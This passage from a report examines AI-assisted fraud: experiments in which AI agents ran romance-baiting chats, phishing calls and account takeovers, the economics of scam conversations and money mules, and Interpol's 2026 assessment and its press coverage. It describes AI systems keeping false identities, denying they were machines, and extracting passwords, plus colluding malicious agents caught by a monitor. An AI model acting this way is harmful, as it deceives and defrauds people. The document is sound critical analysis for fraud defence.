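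Ten participants (46 per cent) did so for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human. They also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of all their messages. Some briefly suspected that they were talking to a machine but accepted its denials. When the agent forgot a participant's name, the participant accepted its apology for being forgetful. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, which the researchers attributed to hindsight. Perhaps the participants had noticed the oddities during the conversations but given a friendly stranger the benefit of the doubt, as victims of human fraudsters often do.

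This result does not show that AI is more than twice as good at romance baiting as a scam-centre worker. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal duties. Real scammers have months of practice, and many face punishment if they miss their targets. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, and some participants may have preferred the productivity tool. The participants had agreed to keep talking, whereas most people who get a message from a stranger never answer.

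The best-supported result is that an AI system kept up a false identity for a week with people who did not know they might be talking to one. Whether an AI could do this had been in doubt, and it is the work that occupied most of the staff in the Myanmar division. However, many real courtships last much longer than a week, and installing a free app is a small favour compared with sending someone one's savings.

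### Phone calls and taking the money

Two studies from 2024 tested AI on the telephone. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built a system that called people and held the conversation by itself (*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*). Their 240 participants each played the secretary of an invented company and took three calls, one of them fraudulent. In the fraudulent call, the AI tried to obtain a password or another secret, for example by posing as a colleague from IT support.

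The AI agent succeeded with 52 per cent of the participants, and each success cost between USD 0.50 and USD 1.16. The rate was 77 per cent among people told only to behave professionally, and 33 per cent among those told that they had a duty to protect the company's information and that fraudsters had already attacked the company by phone. The researchers warn against applying these rates directly to real life. Role-players lose nothing by giving away an invented password, and paid participants may feel that a good secretary should be helpful. The effect of the warnings is more informative, because every group played the same role.

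*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent could operate a victim's accounts once it had the passwords. A researcher played a gullible victim who answered the agent's questions, and the agent then logged in to real websites to take money or data. It succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts (36 per cent). The bank transfer worked once in five tries. That call lasted about three minutes, and the agent took 26 actions, repeating several that had failed. Many of the failures in other scams came from mishearing a password or username. Better speech recognition removes errors of that kind, so later models could succeed more often than those of 2024.

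These two studies tested persuasion and real accounts separately, and neither showed an agent talking an unwilling person out of their money. Researchers can't ethically take people's savings, so their experiments end with a click, an invented secret or a free app, and how likely a victim is to pay is still a guess.

The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that once a victim trusts the low-level worker in a scam centre, a senior specialist takes over to ask for money, because a clumsy request could waste weeks of preparation. The specialist has to notice when the victim hesitates and improvise an answer. The fake trading platform needs little work. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy cost a little over USD 200.

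Gressel and colleagues expect specialists to keep handling the payments even after AI takes over the earlier conversations, but they also write, somewhat inconsistently, that full automation looks inevitable. The first prediction fits the gangs' incentives better for now. There are few specialists, so replacing them would save little, and a mistake at the payment stage costs a gang much more than an awkward greeting does.

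### Why the cash-out is hardest to automate

A fraudster who has got into a bank account does not yet have the money. Florêncio and Herley, in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), explain that banks can trace and reverse ordinary transfers after the fraud is discovered. The thief therefore sends the money to a mule, who forwards it in an irreversible form, such as a wire transfer abroad.

Suppose a thief moves USD 100 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps USD 10 as a commission and forwards USD 90 to the thief. When the victim complains, the bank restores the USD 100 and reclaims it from the mule, who has only USD 10 of it left and must find the other USD 90. The thief keeps the USD 90, and the mule bears the loss, or the mule's bank does if the mule cannot pay.

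Each mule is useful only until the first victim complains, or sooner if the bank notices that the account receives money and immediately sends most of it on. Many banks ask customers to make irreversible transfers in person or confirm them by phone. A large transfer through a mule attracts the bank's attention and may tempt the mule to keep the money, while a small one wastes an account that will soon be closed. Florêncio and Herley concluded that mules, not stolen passwords, were the scarce resource in online fraud, which would explain why criminals sold access to victims' accounts for only about 5 per cent of the money in them.

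An AI agent could write the job advertisements that attract mules and send them instructions. But it would still need accounts in the names of people who pass a bank's identity checks and are willing to visit a branch. Criminals try to get around those checks with AI-generated photos, as Group-IB found in its loan case, but a bank can freeze a fake customer's account as easily as a mule's.

The argument dates from 2010 and relies on American rules about transfers the account holder did not authorise. Victims of romance baiting send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall. So the gang has less need of mules to make the payment irreversible, but must still turn the cryptocurrency into money it can spend without being identified. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that laundering was too important to leave to automation. None of these experiments tested the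 cash-out, so the claim that it is the hardest stage to automate is based on economic reasoning and testimony.

### What a conversation is worth

Whether a gang gains from AI depends on what its conversations cost and bring in. For one target, this is

expected profit = *p* × *L* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the target pays, *L* is the loss, meaning the amount the gang receives if the target does pay, and *c* is the cost of the conversation. Approaching someone is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *c* divided by *L*.

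Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why so many fraudulent emails tell an absurd story. In one online collection, 51 per cent of the emails named Nigeria as the source of a promised fortune and a further 34 per cent named another West African country, although nearly everyone associates such stories with fraud. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange that a person has to carry on. The scammer loses most on people who reply, take up days of work and then become suspicious. An absurd email puts these people off at the start. A more believable one would bring in more replies and probably more victims, but less profit.

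Herley writes *d* for the share of people who would pay, *G* for the net gain from each of them and *C* for the cost of an attempt. Approaching everyone is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). This is the same condition as before, because *G* is the loss *L* minus *C*, so *G* + *C* equals *L*. If one person in a hundred would pay, the net gain from each victim has to be more than 99 times the cost of an attempt.

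When few people would pay, scammers have to be very selective, so they miss most of those who would. In some of Herley's calculations, making such people ten times rarer cuts the number of victims a thousandfold. Herley inferred this from a model and the wording of emails, without asking any scammers, but the scam-centre insiders later described much the same practice. Workers ask new contacts early on about their job, family and investing experience, and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

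A gang has less reason to drop people who look doubtful if software conducts the conversation. In an invented example, 1,100 people answer a gang's first message. Of these, 100 look promising and have a 4 per cent chance of paying, while 1,000 look doubtful and have a 0.5 per cent chance. Anyone who pays loses USD 5,000. Each conversation costs the gang USD 60 if a worker conducts it and USD 5 if an AI agent does.

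| Group | People | Expected takings per person | Profit per person with a worker | Profit per person with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 100 | USD 200 | USD 140 | USD 195 |
| Doubtful | 1,000 | USD 25 | −USD 35 | USD 20 |

With human workers, the gang does best by talking only to the promising people, and can expect four victims and a profit of USD 14,000. If it talked to everyone, it would lose USD 21,000. With the agent, which is no more persuasive than the workers, the gang does best by talking to all 1,100 people, and can expect nine victims and a profit of USD 39,500.

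Lower costs also make it profitable to defraud poorer people. At a 0.5 per cent chance of success, a conversation that costs USD 60 pays off only if the victim has more than USD 12,000 to lose. A conversation that costs USD 5 pays off if the victim has more than USD 1,000 to lose.

Heiding and colleagues made a similar calculation for phishing emails with more realistic numbers. They assumed USD 136 per successful fraud and about USD 16,000 to develop the tool. They had no data on how many clicks lead to a loss, so they used rates from legitimate marketing. At a middling rate of 2.35 per cent, automated phishing broke even at about 10,200 targets, and at the lowest rate, 0.6 per cent, at about 54,100. But they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which Herley's argument depends on, and they acknowledge that this probably makes their profit estimates too high.

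It isn't certain that AI had made long conversations cheaper by early 2026. The experiments' costs of a few cents or dollars were for single emails and short calls. A courtship takes thousands of messages, and the insiders said that captive workers cost less than AI. If so, the fall from USD 60 to USD 5 in the example had not yet happened in the scam centres. Gressel and colleagues expect AI to become cheaper, and police raids could make holding captive workers more expensive.

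### What limits the profit

Cheap conversations do not help a gang much if few people fall for them. In the example, if doubtful people's chance of paying drops from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, the agent only breaks even on them. Explicit warnings more than halved the success rate in the telephone experiment, though real people may forget a warning they heard months ago. Heavy use of AI could also make people warier, as they get used to friendly messages from strangers. Several gangs may approach the same people, which leaves fewer victims for each.

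Herley suggested fighting scammers with decoys, which are people or programs that pretend to be interested but never pay. Decoys work because they waste a scammer's time. They would work less well against an agent, since each decoy in the example would cost the gang USD 5 instead of USD 60.

Platforms can make scams more expensive by closing accounts. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated a social network on which malicious AI agents worked together to defraud other AI users. A monitoring system scored each account by its public posts and comments and banned the most suspicious ones, which cut the fraud's success rate from 15 to 3 per cent. It caught about three-quarters of the malicious accounts and banned no innocent ones. Real people may be harder to classify than simulated users because they behave in stranger ways. A real gang would also open new accounts, but scam-centre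 insiders say an identity for setting up a profile sells for USD 70 to USD 100. Closing each account after ten conversations would add USD 7 to USD 10 to the cost of each conversation and take up to half of the agent's profit on doubtful people.

Checking only the words of a message is less effective. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through three companies' moderation tools, using only exchanges from before any request for money. None of the tools recognised the fraud, because the messages were friendly and contained nothing abusive or illegal. Email filters can use more information, but they also miss some attacks. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, the security system caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, but 934 got past it and led to incidents.

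A bank can still block a payment after the victim has been persuaded. A retired physician of 85, one of the older people who clicked in the California trial, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. Such checks reduce the gang's income whether a person or an agent did the persuading, but they would have to be very effective to make cheap conversations unprofitable. If banks stopped half of all payments in the example, the agent would still make the gang USD 7.50 from each doubtful person.

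A shortage of mules would limit the gang more strictly. Suppose its mules can move only USD 20,000 before the banks close their accounts. The four victims among the promising people already use up that amount. The agent could persuade five more people, but the gang could not collect their money, so the USD 5,000 spent on the 1,000 extra conversations would be wasted. The gang would still save USD 5,500 by using the agent for the 100 promising people, so it might replace its workers without defrauding anyone new.

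## March 2026: what Interpol forecast and how it argued

Interpol cited none of these experiments in its 2026 assessment. Its argument about AI takes up one page of about 40 and is based on information from police forces, publications by three companies and the judgement of Interpol's own analysts. Its forecast of a significant rise in fraud is based instead on a survey of member countries.

### The summit in Vienna

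Interpol released the assessment on the first day of the Global Fraud Summit in Vienna, which it organised with the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). About 1,400 delegates from more than 124 countries attended, according to the *Global Fraud Summit keynote speech* by Lord Hanson, then the British minister responsible for fraud. The British government sponsored the summit, helped pay for the assessment and funded a task force that Interpol announced the same day.

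Britain had published its own fraud strategy a week earlier and wanted other governments to take fraud more seriously. That is a reason to check the assessment's claims, but there is no sign that Britain's funding shaped them. Interpol rated the future risk as only moderate in three of five regions, which would hardly have helped a sponsor trying to raise alarm.

Interpol drew on police material, private reports, and information from international organisations and academics. It covered fraud against individuals and private organisations but not fraud against governments. When it relied on police material, it mostly used phrases such as "information indicates", which don't show how many reports support a claim. This is understandable because police forces often can't describe open cases in public, but it makes some of the claims impossible to weigh.

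### From cheap tools to more fraud

Interpol's argument that AI will make fraud grow has four steps, and the support for them varies a good deal.

| Step in the argument | What Interpol offers in support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools and fraud-as-a-service make it easier to enter fraud | Data on offenders, information about criminal marketplaces | Police information without counts |
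| AI agents can already run entire schemes | Anthropic's extortion case | One private report |
| AI helps fraudsters reach more people and makes each contact more convincing | Member countries' reports of deepfakes, Chainalysis's study | Police observations for the examples, a private report for the overall effect |
| Higher profits make further expansion "very likely" | Chainalysis's ratio of 4.5 | A private figure and an assumption about how criminals respond |

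Interpol's claim about easier entry into fraud is the closest to police work. Interpol describes platforms in the Asia-Pacific region that sell unskilled criminals what they need for a business email compromise, including phishing websites, fake payment pages and testimonials written by bots. It also used member countries' data to profile fraud offenders. It found that they had moderate access to money and equipment, which it takes as a sign that starting a fraud costs little.

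The same profile describes the offenders as highly organized and skilled. That can be true even if entry has become easier, since skilled groups may build the tools and less skilled ones rent them. But the profile shows offenders at only one point in time, so it can't show a change. Interpol would need to compare newcomers to fraud before and after the tools became available, and it gives no such figures.

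Some frauds were easy to get into without AI. In West and Central Africa, Interpol has been following networks that pose as marketing companies and recruit students and unemployed people aged 16 to 25. The recruits pay a fee for a job that doesn't exist, and the network then forces them to recruit relatives, who also pay. The organisers need only messaging apps, mobile money and in-person meetings. Interpol calls this a new trend, so fraud can spread to new groups of offenders for reasons unrelated to AI. Interpol also does not try to separate the effect of AI from that of cryptocurrency or rented tools, and writes that they lowered the barriers "collectively".

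Interpol mentions AI agents only in one sentence of the key findings and one paragraph of the page on technology. That paragraph begins with "today", so Interpol is describing a present ability, not predicting one. Its only source is Anthropic's case, which involved break-ins and blackmail. In the key findings, the sentence about agents comes directly before one that reports a global surge in "these AI-enhanced fraud schemes". The schemes Interpol goes on to name are sextortion and impersonation, including fake kidnappings, and its detailed examples of these involve generative AI. But because the two sentences are next to each other, a reader could easily conclude that police are seeing a surge in fraud run by agents.

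The rest of the argument does not depend on agents. A chatbot that drafts messages for a scam-centre worker also makes it easier to start committing fraud, helps the worker reach more people and may raise profits. So someone who doubts that agents can run whole schemes can still accept the forecast, and a large rise in fraud by 2030 would not prove that Interpol was right about agents.

To illustrate Interpol's point about reach and persuasion, suppose a gang approaches 1,000 people and 1 per cent of them pay, which makes ten victims. If AI lets the gang approach 2,000 people and raises the share who pay to 2 per cent, it has 40 victims. Real gains would probably be smaller, because the extra people would be less promising targets.

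Police have seen AI used to make frauds more convincing. Interpol observed a rise in fake kidnappings in which criminals send AI-generated images or videos of a relative and demand a ransom. In high-value cases in Asia and the Pacific, fraudsters have imitated the voices of chief executives on live phone calls to get around companies' checks. Member countries have reported more synthetic identities made with AI. But Interpol doesn't say how many such cases there were or how often they succeeded. It relies on Chainalysis for the general claim that AI brings in more victims.

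Interpol goes well beyond this evidence when it writes in the introduction that advances in generative AI have made traditional detection methods and prevention messages "largely ineffective". It gives no source for this claim, and still recommends public warnings with examples of current scams, including AI-generated voices. The recommendation is better supported, since warnings worked well in the telephone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues.

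Interpol's last inference is that AI-enabled fraud will expand because it is more profitable. The ratio of 4.5 is weak evidence of higher profits, but the inference would hold even if the advantage were much smaller. Criminals copy profitable methods, and they can buy these tools from the same marketplaces.

However, AI-enabled fraud can grow without total fraud growing. If 20 of 100 gangs use AI now and all 100 do in three years, the number using AI will have increased fivefold, but total losses will rise only if the tools bring in money the gangs would not have taken anyway. A shortage of money mules could prevent that, although laundering services on criminal marketplaces may be easing the shortage.

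### How member countries arrived at HIGH

The forecast came from police forces. Interpol asked each member country how it expected fraud to change at home over the next three to five years. Countries could answer that fraud would cease to exist, diminish significantly, diminish slightly, stabilize, increase or increase significantly. For each of five areas (the economy, society, health, governance and security), they also estimated whether fraud would do no harm or minor, moderate, major or severe harm.

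Interpol combined the answers using what it calls a "weighted analytical methodology". It rated the global risk HIGH, with a significant escalation in fraud. It also rated the risks to the economy, society and security HIGH, and those to governance and health MODERATE.

Interpol does not explain the weights or say how many countries answered, and both could matter a great deal. Suppose it scored the answers from 0 for fraud that no longer exists to 5 for a significant increase, with 3 meaning no change, and that of 100 countries, 60 answered 5 and 40 answered 3. If every country counts equally, the average is 4.2, a little above "increase". If countries are weighted by population, and the 40 have three-quarters of it, the same answers average 3.5, halfway between no change and an increase.

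The regional results are more informative than the global rating. The table's right-hand column shows how much the number of fraud-related Notices and Diffusions from each region rose between 2024 and 2025.

| Region | Overall risk | Expected change in fraud | Areas with HIGH risk | Rise in Notices and Diffusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | HIGH | Significant escalation | Economy, society, governance, security | 60% |
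| Europe | HIGH | Escalation | All five | 69% |
| Americas and the Caribbean | MODERATE | Increase | Economy, society | 40% |
| Asia and the Pacific | MODERATE | Increase | Economy, society | 47% |
| Middle East and North Africa | MODERATE | Stabilisation | Economy | 17% |

Only Africa's forecast is as strong as the global one. The forecasts for the other regions are for an escalation not described as "significant", an increase or, in the Middle East and North Africa, no further growth. Africa and Europe together have roughly half of the world's countries, so their answers may have raised the global result if Interpol counted countries equally. Many countries elsewhere may also have expected a significant increase that the regional summaries didn't show.

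Interpol's risk ratings apparently combine the expected trend in fraud with the expected harm, as risk assessments often do. Countries in the Middle East and North Africa expect fraud to stabilise, but the region's economic risk is rated HIGH because they anticipate major harm. Africa and the Americas both expect moderate harm to governance, but the rating is HIGH in Africa, where countries expect fraud to grow faster, and MODERATE in the Americas. The ratings are neither probabilities nor rates of growth, so nobody can convert them into a prediction such as "losses will double by 2030".

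Police officers are reasonable people to ask because they see cases that never reach the news and know which kinds are taking up more of their time. But their view is limited to what victims report, and an understaffed force has some reason to expect the worst. Interpol did not compare member countries' earlier forecasts with what happened later, which would have helped readers decide how much to trust this one.

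### Where AI enters the forecast

Interpol doesn't mention AI in its chapter on global projections. The questions it describes there concern how much fraud and harm countries expect, not what they think will cause it. In the key findings at the front of the assessment, Interpol makes the same forecast but explains it, saying it expects fraud to escalate significantly "mainly due to increased availability of AI technology and low barriers to entry".

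Countries may have given reasons in comments that Interpol did not publish. If they did not, the word "mainly" comes from Interpol's analysts, who had read the private reports as well as the survey. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not have the backing of every police force that responded.

The regional chapters do not make the link any clearer. If AI were the main reason Interpol expected more fraud, the regions with the most alarming reports of AI use should tend to have the most alarming forecasts. Africa fits this pattern, as Interpol describes criminals there using deepfakes and automated phishing tools at scale. But Europe has a HIGH rating even though Interpol's account of fraud there never mentions AI and concentrates on malware, money mules, malicious QR codes and callers who pose as the police. Asia and the Pacific has a MODERATE rating, despite having some of the most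 detailed examples of AI use in the assessment.

This comparison is rough, because Interpol says elsewhere that all regions have reported AI-generated images in sextortion cases, so criminals are using AI in Europe too. The chapters also describe recent cases, while the forecast covers the years ahead. Still, a reader who had only the regional chapters would be more likely to name digital payments and organised crime as the main causes.

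In October 2022, six weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Interpol (2022) published an earlier survey of its members. More than 70 per cent of respondents expected crimes such as ransomware and phishing to increase within three to five years. The survey asked about different crimes, so its results are not directly comparable with those of 2026, but they show that police forces can make a similar forecast without having AI in mind.

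Interpol cites FBI figures showing that reported losses in the United States rose from nearly USD 4 billion in 2020 to USD 16.6 billion in 2024, an average increase of roughly 40 per cent a year. Most of that growth came before criminals had capable AI agents. If losses keep rising at a similar pace, the increase alone will not show whether AI was the main cause. To determine that, investigators would have to record which frauds used AI and what it did in them.

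### What 54 per cent more Notices means

Interpol has one global figure of its own that shows a rapid change, a 54 per cent rise in the number of fraud-related Notices and Diffusions between 2024 and 2025. It counted those with an offence code for banking or financial fraud, commercial fraud or both, but did not publish the underlying totals.

Interpol officials interpreted this number differently on the same day. The key findings and Interpol's press release cite it as evidence that police are working together more effectively. Secretary General Urquiza used it in his opening speech to show that the threat was accelerating, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). Darren Jones, Interpol's executive director for partnerships and planning, partly accepted both interpretations. He told the summit that police were getting better at using the tools "to some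 degree", but that the growth was "born out of necessity".

Jones's reading is sensible, but the figure cannot confirm it because Red Notices depend on police activity as well as crime. A gang with 12 known fugitives can lead to 12 Notices, while a scheme with thousands of victims but only one known organiser may lead to one. A Notice issued in 2025 can also concern a fraud from several years earlier.

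Two features of the count may have made the rise look larger. Police could send Silver Notices in 2025 but not in 2024. Interpol also counted only "valid" Notices and Diffusions. If this means those still in force on the day of the count, then more from 2024 than from 2025 had already dropped out because police had found the suspect. Judging the size of either effect would require the totals, which are not available.

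Reported national losses do not always move in the same direction as the number of Notices. In Singapore, reported losses fell in 2025 to about USD 721 million, while fraud-related Notices and Diffusions from Asia and the Pacific rose by 47 per cent. In Britain, losses rose by 33 per cent in a year, according to the City of London Police.

The regional increases in Notices and Diffusions are consistent with the forecasts. Europe and Africa had the largest increases and the two HIGH ratings, and the region that expected stabilisation had the smallest increase. Fraud may be growing fastest in Europe and Africa, or police forces that have recently put more work into fraud may both send more requests and expect more cases. Because both measures come from the same police forces, neither independently confirms the other.

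The key findings state that European countries issued the majority of these Notices and Diffusions, but the detailed chapter gives their share as 38 per cent, followed by 28 per cent for Asia and the Pacific. Interpol notes at the front that the assessment "has not been formally edited", which may explain the error. There is a more serious discrepancy about the 1,500 fraud cases that Interpol supported in the same period. According to the transcript, Jones said that police had seized USD 1.1 billion in these cases and returned it to victims, but the assessment gives that figure as the amount victims reported losing.

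### What Interpol did not claim

Urquiza described the industrialization of fraud as already happening and named AI as only one of its causes. In its assessment, Interpol similarly writes that AI is accelerating industrialization, which implies that it had already begun. It also writes that investment fraud in Africa has moved to an industrialized model based on scam centres and polished mobile apps.

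Jones went further at the summit and spoke of an "industrial revolution in global fraud". He was referring to organised networks taking over from opportunistic criminals and opening scam centres around the world. He discussed technology and AI later in the speech, as a separate change. In Interpol's account, then, fraud had already reached an industrial scale through human workers, many of them captives, rather than through AI agents.

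Interpol did not estimate how common agents are, how many frauds they had run or how much they had stolen. Its assessment includes no police case in which an agent carried out a fraud from start to finish. Interpol also did not predict when agents might take over a given share of the work.

The speeches in Vienna suggest that agents were not Interpol's main concern. In the transcript, neither Urquiza's opening address nor Jones's presentation of the assessment mentions them. Both men talked about synthetic voices and fabricated videos that imitate people the victim knows, and Jones also mentioned ready-made kits for false identities.

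The press release gives AI more prominence than the assessment does. The assessment's key findings begin with police cooperation, and AI comes fourth. They leave out the 4.5 figure, which appears elsewhere in the assessment, where Interpol calls it an estimate. The release's first finding is that AI-enhanced fraud "is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods", with no mention of an estimate, and the claim about agents comes next. Of the AI claims, these two have the narrowest evidence.

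### What Interpol recommended about AI

Most of Interpol's recommendations, such as better reporting systems and more support for victims, would make sense even if AI did not exist. Those that mention AI are mainly about deepfakes and other generated material. Interpol wants investigators to learn to recognise AI-generated content and look for signs of who made it. It also recommends collecting fraud reports centrally so police can quickly spot repeated tactics, including ones that use AI.

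Interpol's innovation centre had already begun some of this work through Project SynthWave, which Japan supports. The project brings together police, experts and academics from ten Southeast Asian countries to study AI-generated media and write guidelines for detecting it. Detection is more useful when the evidence includes a recording or image than in a long text conversation, where nothing may look artificial.

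Interpol also asks governments to make it a crime to use generative AI maliciously for impersonation, voice cloning and large-scale deception. Fraud is already a crime, but a new offence might let police act against someone who clones a voice for a scam before any victim has paid. It could also make cooperation between countries easier, since many extradition treaties apply only to acts that are crimes in both countries.

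Differences in national law are an obstacle. Candice Welsh, a director at UNODC, told the summit that countries had no agreed definition of fraud. Many of their laws date from a time when one person deceived another directly, and they fit poorly with schemes that manipulate electronic data. They would fit even less well with an AI agent that deceives victims without its operator speaking to them, but Interpol's proposal refers only to generative AI.

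None of the recommendations deals specifically with agents. Interpol encourages banks, technology companies, telephone operators and police to share information, but asks nothing specific of AI developers. This is surprising because the assessment's only example of an agent came from a developer that had reviewed its own users' activity. Police would have struggled to discover from the victims' side how much of the work the AI had done.

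On 17 March, eleven companies, including the AI developers Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a separate voluntary accord against online scams, according to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna* (2026). Their commitments cover prevention, detection and public awareness.

Interpol recommends that more countries use I-GRIP and similar arrangements for stopping payments. This recommendation does not mention AI, but it is the one most likely to work against agents, because these arrangements work equally well whether a human worker or an agent persuaded the victim.

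### Operation Shadow Storm and the anti-scam centres

Interpol announced two further measures with the assessment. One was Operation Shadow Storm, an international task force funded by the British Home Office to fight scam centres. Police regularly close these centres, but their leaders hide behind intermediaries and shell companies, and Interpol says they remain hard to identify. The task force is meant to reach them by investigating the frauds together with related cybercrime and human trafficking.

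The taskforce was to start in Southeast Asia, according to the UK government's *Global taskforce launched to hunt down overseas scammers* (2026). Investigators from different countries would pool what they knew about the gangs' bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, phone numbers and social media profiles. Police would then freeze the accounts, cut off communications and raid the sites at the same time. Urquiza described this as a new way of working for Interpol, with teams built around particular criminal networks and specialised officers sent where most needed.

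Scam centres are an easier target than software because they need buildings, guards and a supply of recruits. If agents replaced most of the workers, raids would free fewer captives and yield less evidence. Investigators could still trace the accounts and wallets, so that part of the plan would remain useful. Successful raids might encourage automation by making captive labour more expensive, a possibility that Interpol does not discuss.

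The other measure was a set of guidelines for countries that want to set up a national anti-scam centre. Interpol based them on approaches that had worked for police forces around the world. Britain was building a similar centre. The Wilson Center describes it as a GBP 30 million Online Crime Centre where government, police, banks, telephone companies and technology platforms would work together to block scam messages and freeze accounts in real time.

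The European commissioner Magnus Brunner told a story in Vienna that shows why such centres might be useful. A German police officer stopped a fraudulent transfer of about EUR 100,000 to a cryptocurrency platform in Hong Kong. He succeeded because he had the phone number of a colleague at Europol, the European Union's police agency, who happened to know someone at the platform. According to the United Nations transcript, Brunner complained that the rescue had depended on chance. A national centre would give officers a permanent contact for such requests.

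## Spring 2026: how journalists, analysts and security firms reacted

Some journalists and security firms took Interpol to mean that criminals were already using AI agents to run frauds, while others took it to mean that this might happen later. Interpol had written only that agents *can* run a whole scheme, and gave no estimate of how often they do. Many early articles followed its press release, which put the claim about agents in the first bullet point.

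### From "can" to "are"

On 16 March, the day Interpol released the assessment, the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) reported that "scamsters are leveraging" agentic AI. ThePrint ran the story in India as *Financial frauds cost global economy over USD 442 bn in 2025* (2026). PTI had used the assessment as well as the press release, since the story mentions the faked voices of executives in Asia and the Pacific, which the release leaves out. But the assessment's only example, an extortion case reported by Anthropic, supports only the claim that one criminal had used an agent, not that scammers in general were doing so.

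PTI also changed the meaning of the profit figure. The press release gives the 4.5 ratio and the claim about agents in separate sentences, but PTI joined them, writing that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable "as agentic AI systems are now capable" of running complete campaigns. This wording presents agents as the reason for the higher profits, although Chainalysis had studied payments to vendors of generative AI. Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) makes the same connection.

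Kaye (2026) was more careful, writing on the same day in *Global fraud summit told AI scams and sextortion are driving industrial-scale crime* that agents could run "major parts of a fraud campaign". This is weaker than Interpol's wording and closer to what Anthropic had observed. A day later, however, TechNadu's *INTERPOL Warns of Escalating Global Financial Fraud Threat* described criminals using agents to run campaigns from start to finish.

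At the end of March, This Week in Fraud (2026), a fraud-prevention newsletter, published the strongest version of the warning. It said agents were "already handling the entire campaign lifecycle" without direct human control. Interpol did not use the word "already" or rule out human control, and Anthropic's report describes a human operator who instructed the agent.

The same issue of the newsletter contains evidence that people were still doing some of the most important work. Scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos were recruiting people known as "AI models" to appear on live video calls while software replaced their faces with the ones victims expected to see. One applicant, a 24-year-old from Uzbekistan who spoke four languages, asked for USD 7,000 a month. The compounds wanted each model to make around 100 calls a day, according to Humanity Research Consultancy, whose findings the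 newsletter summarised. These calls often persuade the victim to pay. If an agent could do this job reliably, the compounds would have little reason to consider such a salary.

BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, went furthest in treating the assessment as proof, writing in a blog post that Interpol's report "describes a threat that has arrived". The post is undated, but it says Interpol reached its conclusions "thirteen months" after an earlier post from April 2025. Interpol published its report 11 months after that post, so the writer was probably counting to the time of writing, May 2026.

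The author had predicted in 2025 that criminals would adopt agents quickly and now treated Interpol's warning as confirmation. But the post describes no case of an agent committing fraud, and the Anthropic report in its further reading list is about espionage rather than financial crime. Interpol had based its claim about agents on a single private report, so its assessment added little independent support for the prediction.

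### Not yet in mass use

TechRadar's *Cybercriminals using AI for fraud are making far more profit, Interpol claims* presents agents as a future risk. Its summary says agentic AI "could enable autonomous end-to-end fraud in future". Further down, the article quotes Interpol's statement that agents can run complete campaigns, but adds that criminals do not yet use them on the same scale as generative AI. It leaves open whether they ever will, because agents have "yet to fully materialize in the legal world, too".

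TechRadar credits its story to The Register, a technology news site. The excerpts from The Register's article in Briefly, a news digest, cover profits, voice clones and ready-made deepfake kits but not agents, so the doubts may be TechRadar's own.

Interpol had not written that agents were rare, or that they were common, so TechRadar was adding a judgement, as PTI had done. TechRadar's judgement fits better with what scam-centre insiders had told Gressel and colleagues. However, its words "in future" understate Interpol's claim, which was about a present ability.

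### Where "industrial scale" came from

In one short version of the warning, fraud will reach an "industrial scale" once criminals adopt AI agents. This wording has no known Interpol source. The phrase "industrial scale" appears in neither the assessment nor the press release, and the two Interpol officials who presented the findings in Vienna did not mention agents.

Kaye's article of 16 March comes closest to the claim that AI agents could industrialize financial crime. According to Kaye, Interpol was warning that AI-enhanced scams, sextortion and scam centres "are accelerating financial crime on an industrial scale". The phrase is Kaye's, and it describes the present. On 17 March TechNadu applied it to extortion by scam centres, and the security company Bitdefender used it for the fraud that police had uncovered in an operation across 72 countries. None of the three said that the industrial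 scale depended on AI agents.

The short version of the warning, that AI agents could industrialize financial crime, probably arose through gradual paraphrase. On 23 March Plenitude Consulting's *INTERPOL published its 2026 Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) summarised one finding as "industrialisation of fraud" and explained it by agents' ability to automate scams "at scale". Interpol had used "industrialization" about AI in general and had not written "at scale" about agents. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, blamed AI, cheap digital tools and criminal collaboration for the escalation that Interpol expected. Urquiza had named the same three as causes of an industrialization already under way. Anyone who combined the two summaries would conclude that agents were going to industrialize fraud.

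The Register may also have contributed. In Briefly's summary of its article, AI tools "have industrialized cybercrime", but these tools are deepfake kits and software for polishing messages. Digital Watch's *Interpol warns AI is increasing scale and accessibility of cybercrime* reported that Interpol's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, mentioned chatbots and automated phishing services when he discussed in May how AI was making fraud accessible to more people.

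In the short version of the warning, agents will industrialize fraud, so there would still be time to prevent this if few criminal agents existed. Interpol, however, thought that fraud had already industrialized with human workers. This difference affects how one would test the warning.

### What happened to the numbers

Interpol's press release left the word "estimated" out of the profit figure, but journalists who worked from the assessment tended to keep it. The Irish Examiner quoted the full sentence, and The Register referred to "Interpol's latest estimates". TechRadar and SC Media, whose summary closely follows TechRadar's, attributed the figure to Interpol without calling it an estimate.

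Others changed how the figure was described. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* attributed it to "investigators", which suggests police work rather than a company's analysis of cryptocurrency payments. *Interpol and UNODC Sound Alarm on AI-Driven Fraud at Global Vienna Summit*, from the news aggregator Particle News, presented it as a maximum. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Fraud Campaigns Surge, Causing $442 Billion in Losses*, which summarises an article from The Cyber Express, replaced profit with revenue, probably by mistake, although revenue is what Chainalysis had measured.

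| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
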